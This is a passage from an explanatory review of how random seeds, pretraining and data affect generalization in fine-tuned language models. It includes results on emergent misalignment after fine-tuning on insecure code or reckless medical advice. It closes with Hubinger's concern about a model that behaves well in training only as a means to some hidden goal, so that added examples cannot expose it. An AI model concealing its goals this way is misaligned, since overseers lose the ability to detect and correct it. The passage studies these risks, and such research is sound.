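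They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). The table gives the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code, so a positive number means the model was more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code.

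| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
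| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in the first two models and inconsistent in the next three, where it was significant with only one of the two seeds. But the two seeds' scores can be close even when only one is significant. The p-values give a rough estimate of each score's uncertainty, and if the two seeds' scores are about equally uncertain, none of these three models shows a statistically significant difference between seeds.

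The clearest difference is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the researchers classify as showing no emergent misalignment. The same rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the difference between its two seeds. If the seed had no effect, the chance of at least one difference that large among the 11 models with two seeds would be about 5%, so this is only weak evidence that the seed matters.

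The experiment also doesn't show that both seeds had the same ID performance. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much each model had learned about writing insecure code, but they scaled the results so that every run's final skill counts as 100%. A run with more misalignment might have learned the narrow task better.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, accounted for how well each run learned the narrow task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest alignment difference among these pairs shrank as they evaluated more responses, so much of it was probably noise. They found no sign of a separate group of runs that learned the financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. However,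 they varied the schedule rather than the seed, and tested this on only one model and dataset.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixtures of these behaviors. They also point out that the usual rates depend on the evaluation questions, the model that scores the answers and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. Two seeds with the same overall score may therefore behave differently, and a difference between two seeds' scores may disappear under another evaluation.

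### Whether larger models vary less

The reward models provide the best evidence about size because the tasks and training method were the same at every size. The gap between reward models with the same pretraining seed and those with different ones remained as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion weights. But each size had only five pretraining seeds, so a modest change in the spread could have gone unnoticed.

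Ginjala and colleagues repeated their speech experiment with an 8-billion-weight model but only three seeds. Error rates varied by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice, where the smaller model's range was more than three times as large. Part of that difference arises because the smaller model had six runs, which usually span about 1.5 times as much as three. After adjusting for this, the larger model's spread was a little under half the smaller one's. If the true spreads were equal and the error rates normally distributed, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five.

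In Yang and Park's Pythia experiment, the ten larger models varied more on unfamiliar questions than the ten smaller ones. The larger models also had higher average accuracy, so they had more room to differ. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5, the larger model had no failing group, but it also trained for longer. There is no consistent sign that larger models vary less on OOD data, though nobody has run enough seeds on models with many billions of weights to know.

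The average severity of emergent misalignment had a correlation of 0.67 with model size, mostly because of a few models with 200 billion weights or more. The largest models also came from different families than most of the smaller ones. Two seeds per model are too few to show whether the spread between seeds changes with size.

### Longer pretraining and different training data

Yang and Park also tested whether further pretraining makes runs more alike. For 266 of their city networks, they fine-tuned the checkpoint where the pretraining loss first reached a fixed value, which took 230,000 to 656,000 steps. After fine-tuning, OOD accuracy ranged from 8% to 45%, even though the checkpoints had nearly identical pretraining loss.

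These results correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy of the same runs after full pretraining. The extra training therefore mostly preserved the differences between seeds. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because networks that reached the chosen loss late had little or no pretraining left.

The fine-tuning seed mattered most for networks of middling quality. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with 14 seeds each. The best network always scored between 34% and 45%, and the two worst never exceeded 10%, but one in between scored from 9% to 31%. An experiment that varies only the fine-tuning seed could show a large or a small effect depending on which pretrained network it uses.

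Other evidence about pretraining is indirect. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger Pythia models' predictions of ordinary text became more alike late in pretraining, but they did not measure behavior after fine-tuning. RoBERTa's runs did not form clear clusters as BERT's did, but RoBERTa's longer pretraining did not consistently reduce the variation on HANS.

Changing the fine-tuning data alone can have a large effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. The alignment test included questions about human safety, so the medical examples were much closer to it than the code. Closer training data may make the outcome more predictable because the test is then less out-of-distribution.

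More data of the same kind does not necessarily reduce seed-to-seed variation. In the speech experiment, increasing the training set from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings raised the standard deviation across seeds by 37%. With four seeds, making three passes through the 460 hours instead of one raised the standard deviation of the ethnicity gap by 20%. Adding 500 hours of more difficult recordings reduced the seed effect on most measures but did not remove it. The variety of the recordings may matter more than their number. Ginjala and colleagues tested this by changing the mixture without adding recordings, but six seeds were too few to give a significant result.

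## What a sample of runs says about the next run

Twelve of the hundred BERT models ended up in the smaller loss basin. If each new seed is an independent draw, the next run has an estimated 12% chance of ending up there too. Another hundred seeds would probably give a different count, so this estimate has a margin of error.

### Estimating how often a strategy appears

If the true rate is p, the share observed in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval contains every p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations. If the observed share is 12 runs in 100, the interval extends from about 7% to 20%. Narrowing it to two percentage points on either side would take about 1,000 runs.

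Small samples often miss such a group altogether. The probability that n runs include no member of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 12%, that is 68% for three runs, 53% for five and 28% for ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member, we need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

or 24 runs. Since the rate itself is uncertain, the number could be as low as 14 (at 20%) or as high as 42 (at 7%).

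In the grammatical-acceptability experiment of Juneja and colleagues, one run in 48 stood apart, which is too little evidence to estimate the rate of such outliers precisely. The 95% interval for that rate extends from about 0.05% to 11%. Even if the true rate were 1 in 48, another 48 runs would have a 36% chance of containing no outlier. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that chance probably determined whether a second cluster appeared.

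These intervals cover only sampling error. They take for granted that the method sorted the runs into the right groups.

When results have two peaks, a mean and standard deviation can hide the share of runs that score low. Suppose 12% of runs score 10% on a diagnostic set and the rest score 90%. The mean is 80.4% and the standard deviation is 26 points, although no run scores near 80%. A reader who assumed a bell curve would expect about 1% of runs to score below 20%, but 12% do. A sample of ten runs also has a 28% chance of including only runs that score 90%, in which case the reported mean would be 90% with no spread.

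Dodge and colleagues found two peaks of this kind on two of their small datasets, with one peak near the score for always giving the most frequent answer. In such cases, reporting every run's score, or each group's average and share of runs, is more informative.

### When the estimate stops applying

An estimated frequency applies to new runs with the same architecture, data, optimizer and distribution of seeds, where the seed controls the same random choices. In the grammatical-acceptability runs, for example, the training script apparently gave every network the same starting output layer, so only the data order varied. The 12% figure describes runs that all started from the same pretrained BERT.

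As in the map of induction circuits, changing how the starting weights are drawn can change how often a strategy appears, even if each set of weights still leads to the same result. Changing the data, the architecture or the optimizer can change the result that a given set of weights leads to. Even small changes can have a large effect. In the sorting experiment, slightly larger starting weights in one layer made every run learn a solution that only a minority had learned before.

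If the old rate was 12%, finding five or more members of the group in ten runs under the new conditions would be strong evidence of an increase, because that would happen only about 0.4% of the time at the old rate. Finding none would be only weak evidence of a decrease.

### Separating starting weights from data order

To find out how much each source of chance contributes, researchers can use a crossed design, which combines every set of starting weights with every data order. The score of a run with weights i and order j is

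yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the average effect of the weights, bⱼ is the average effect of the order, and cᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the combination. The total variance is σₐ² + σ_b² + σ_c². Among runs with the same starting weights it is σ_b² + σ_c², so subtracting this from the total gives σₐ².

Dodge and colleagues used this design on four tasks, with up to 25 settings of each source and 2,100 runs in all. They concluded that the two sources matter about equally. Their figures also imply that neither matters much by itself. On the paraphrase task, fixing either one lowered the standard deviation only from 0.061 to 0.058 or 0.059. By the subtraction above, each source alone accounts for at most about 10% of the variance, and the combination for more than 80%. The combination's share also includes hardware noise, because each combination was run only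 once.

Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst starting weights differed significantly (p < 0.05) on every task, as did the best and worst data orders. But they chose the extremes after seeing the results. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, comparing the highest average with the lowest would typically give a p-value below 0.01. Three of their eight comparisons gave p-values clearly smaller than that: starting weights on the paraphrase task (p = 0.000002) and on a small entailment task (p = 0.0003), and data order on the largest task (p = 0.00001).

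In a newer experiment on their city task, Yang and Park paired the starting weights of each of ten pretraining runs with the data orders of the other nine. Three of the original runs had scored at least 30% on the OOD test, but only two of the 90 new combinations did. The starting weights of the highest-scoring original run averaged 15% with other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with other weights. The two best new combinations scored 36% and 35%, each higher than both of the original runs that supplied its weights and data order.

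A run's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under other data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other initial weights. Correlations from ten runs are very imprecise, so moderate effects remain possible. Still, recombining the initial weights and data orders of good runs gave results much like those of new seeds. About 5% of all 278 runs reached a score of 30%, compared with 2% of the new combinations.

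In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, changing either source of variation alone could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 points. This also suggests that the result depends on the combination of the two, though it doesn't measure how much.

When sources of randomness interact strongly, their effects measured one at a time don't add up to their combined effect. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the spread in an image generator's quality score, which measures how closely its images resemble real ones. The standard deviation was 0.336 when only the random noise in training varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights varied, 0.221 when only the data order varied, and 0.438 when all three varied together. The separate variances add up to 0.248, but the combined variance was 0.192. Each one-at-a-time experiment includes the interactions between the source it varies and the others, so the sum counts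 those interactions more than once.

Crossed designs also complicate the counting of runs. The average over I sets of weights and J orders has variance

σₐ²/I + σ_b²/J + σ_c²/(IJ).

Li and colleagues trained 15 networks per setting, using three data orders. If only the order mattered, the 15 networks would amount to three independent draws.

A larger test set does not make up for having few training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained to act in simulated grid worlds, separates differences between training seeds from differences between maps and from luck in a single evaluation. Testing on more maps reduces the error from maps and evaluation luck, but only more training runs reduce the error from seeds. On BERT's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where the standard deviation across seeds was 12 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of nearly 4 points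 however many sentences the test contains.

### The debate over path dependence

In 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger published *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on how much the result of training depends on chance events during it. They describe two extremes and mostly do not take a side.

When path dependence is high, the circuits a network learns early differ between runs and persist to the end. Repeated runs should therefore give different results, but inspecting a network halfway through training should reveal much about the finished network. Early circuits may persist because they already handle part of the task, which leaves little gradient for alternatives. When path dependence is low, later circuits replace the early ones, and the order of learning doesn't matter. Repeated runs should then end up much the same, even if they look different halfway through.

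In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. The hundred BERT runs supported high path dependence. Grokking supported low path dependence, because the network eventually reaches the exact solution whatever it learned first. So did a study which found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling of weights does when samples that fit the training data badly are discarded. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

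Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether consistency between runs trades off against consistency over time. Later experiments suggest that the two don't always trade off. BERT models fine-tuned on duplicate questions formed different clusters, and runs near the center of a cluster stayed there, as the high-path-dependence position predicts. But the question-formation networks that learned different rules had all scored 0% on the OOD test at some stage, so they were inconsistent over time as well as between runs, and their early behavior didn't reveal the outcome.

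Commenters on the essay disagreed about what "path dependence" means. One expected almost none in most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Another responded with the example of a small network trained for about 100 steps with an added penalty on large weights, then for 5,000 more without it. Its decision boundary still differed from that of a network trained entirely without the penalty. A training procedure might therefore reach the same solution from almost every seed and still be easy to steer to a different one. The first commenter accepted this but wouldn't call it path dependence, since the path hardly matters under the normal range of seeds.

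Repeated runs can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same results from them. A sample of seeds measures how the unaltered procedure behaves. Testing whether a brief intervention would change the outcome requires a separate experiment.

Other commenters doubted that one answer could cover all of machine learning. One suggested that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for particular behaviors, which fits the BERT results well. Another expected more path dependence in reinforcement learning, where a model's behavior affects the data it later learns from.

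In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), Robert Kirk argued that fine-tuning gives consistent results when pretraining has continued until the model nearly stops improving, as with RoBERTa, and variable results when it hasn't, as with BERT. The largest language models of the time had been trained on their data only once, so Kirk expected fine-tuned versions of them to generalize in different ways.

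The evidence for this is weak. Kirk treated the RoBERTa runs as linearly connected, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT runs. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining made some models less stable, and in Yang and Park's experiments it mostly preserved the differences between seeds.

### Choosing a run

The simplest response to seed variation is to train several networks and keep the one that does best on a diagnostic set. Developers already do something similar with ordinary validation data. Kirk notes that researchers training a summarization model from human feedback chose each reward model from 3 to 10 seeds, which improved performance.

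Choosing among runs works only if some of them have the desired behavior. None of the hundred BERT models scored above 4% on the non-entailed passives, so there was no good run to choose. When good runs are rare, finding one can take many attempts. At the 5% rate in Yang and Park's experiment, a 95% chance of getting one would take about 54 pretraining runs. Stopping unpromising runs early saves compute, and Dodge and colleagues found that this often works for validation scores. For OOD behavior, it could discard runs that would have turned out well, since it would have eliminated question-formation networks that later learned the hierarchical rule.

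Picking the best run by its test score and then reporting that same score also overstates the run's accuracy. Suppose ten networks each have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be nearly 8 points too high on average. Jordan's split-half experiment showed the same effect in image classifiers.

Dodge and colleagues' best BERT model reached 77.3% on the small entailment task, compared with 70.0% in earlier reports. They picked it from 625 runs by its score on 277 validation examples. At an error rate of 30%, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points for equally good networks, so the best score among 625 would typically be about 7 points too high. Luck could therefore explain nearly all the improvement, though probably not all of it, because fine-tuned BERT models tend to share mistakes. Dodge and colleagues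 use such gains to warn about comparing models by their best scores.

The remedy is to choose a run on one test and report its score on another, but randomly splitting a diagnostic set may not be enough. HANS sentence pairs from one template are so alike that a run could do well on both halves and still fail on other constructions. Keeping whole constructions out of the set used to choose the run is safer.

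### Combining runs

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks or takes a vote, which cancels errors that differ between runs. The source of the differences may not matter much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit, and that data order helped somewhat more.

Shared errors remain, as they did with the reward models, and the most common strategy tends to win the vote. If 12% of runs follow the right rule and the rest follow a wrong one, a single run is right 12% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 1.4% of the time. Voting makes the result more predictable, which helps only if most runs are right. Disagreement among the runs can still be a useful warning that an input is unusual.

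Averaging the weights instead of the outputs produces one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. But this works only if the averaged weights fall where the loss is low. If five BERT models were drawn at random from the two basins, there would be a 47% chance of getting models from both, and their average might land on the barrier between the basins. Juneja and colleagues suggest that this may be why weight averaging has worked better for image classifiers than for text classifiers.

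Averaging the weights of networks within a basin is safer, but it may not improve their generalization strategy. Interpolating between two BERT models that did well on HANS lowered the MNLI loss noticeably but the HANS loss only slightly. Training the output layer first brings runs closer together and makes them easier to average, but Juneja and colleagues point out that an ensemble of such similar networks would gain less.

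### Adding data that separates the rules

Unlike choosing or combining runs, adding examples on which the rules disagree changes the training procedure, because the wrong rule then increases the training loss. Hubinger's talk describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, and moving the coin around during training would separate the two rules. In question formation, a similar change to the data led the networks to learn the hierarchical rule quickly.

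The timing of such data can matter. Yang and Park pretrained some networks without any statement relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, so the networks formed a separate map for each region. Further training on the missing relations blurred the maps into each other without joining them, and none of 25 runs passed the 20.5% threshold on the OOD test. Lubana and colleagues found that an image classifier could still rely on a misleading box after fine-tuning on clean data.

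Researchers also have to know which rules the added examples should separate. BERT still got every entailed passive wrong when the extra HANS-like training pairs included none. Hubinger's main concern is a harder case, a model that performs well in training only as a means to some other goal. By assumption, such a model gives the intended answer on every training example, including any that researchers add to expose it, so more training examples couldn't distinguish it from a model with the intended goal.
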